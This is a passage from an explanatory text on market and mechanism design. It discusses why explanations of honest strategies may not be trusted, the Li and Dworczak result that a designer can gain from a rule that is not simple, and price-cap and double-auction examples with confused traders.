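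Explanations can fail if people do not trust them. Li notes that the medical matching programme once told applicants that honest ranking was in their interest when it was not, and that Google made a similar mistake about its advertising auctions. Organisers of an Israeli matching procedure for psychology students gave a lecture to show that honesty was best, but some participants remained unconvinced.

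### A designer may gain from a rule that is not simple

Even if people cannot find their best offers, a simple rule is not always the best choice. Li and Dworczak (2024), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, call a rule simple if traders with a given level of sophistication can determine their best strategy. (Jiangtao Li also wrote the paper on strategic simplicity with Börgers, but is not the Li who proposed obvious dominance.) They show that a designer who uses a rule that is not simple cannot predict what traders will do, but may still be better off than with a simple rule, however the traders resolve their confusion. An earlier version of the paper covers this question for several kinds of simplicity, including those based on dominant and obviously dominant strategies.

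Price caps show how this is possible. A seller who can recognise a dominant strategy but has no idea how to form a belief about V would find a posted price of 80 simple, but not a cap of 80, because she could not work out which price to propose. But if her cost is below 80 and she proposes any price between her cost and 80, even one picked at random, every buyer who would have paid 80 still buys, and some others may too. The total gains are therefore at least as large as with the posted price.

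The double auction with α = 1/2 does not protect traders in this way. In the two-price game, a confused low-cost seller might ask 80 and a confused high-value buyer might bid 40, and neither offer is dominated. High-cost sellers ask 80 and low-value buyers bid 40 in any case, so if all low-cost sellers and high-value buyers made these offers, nobody would trade.
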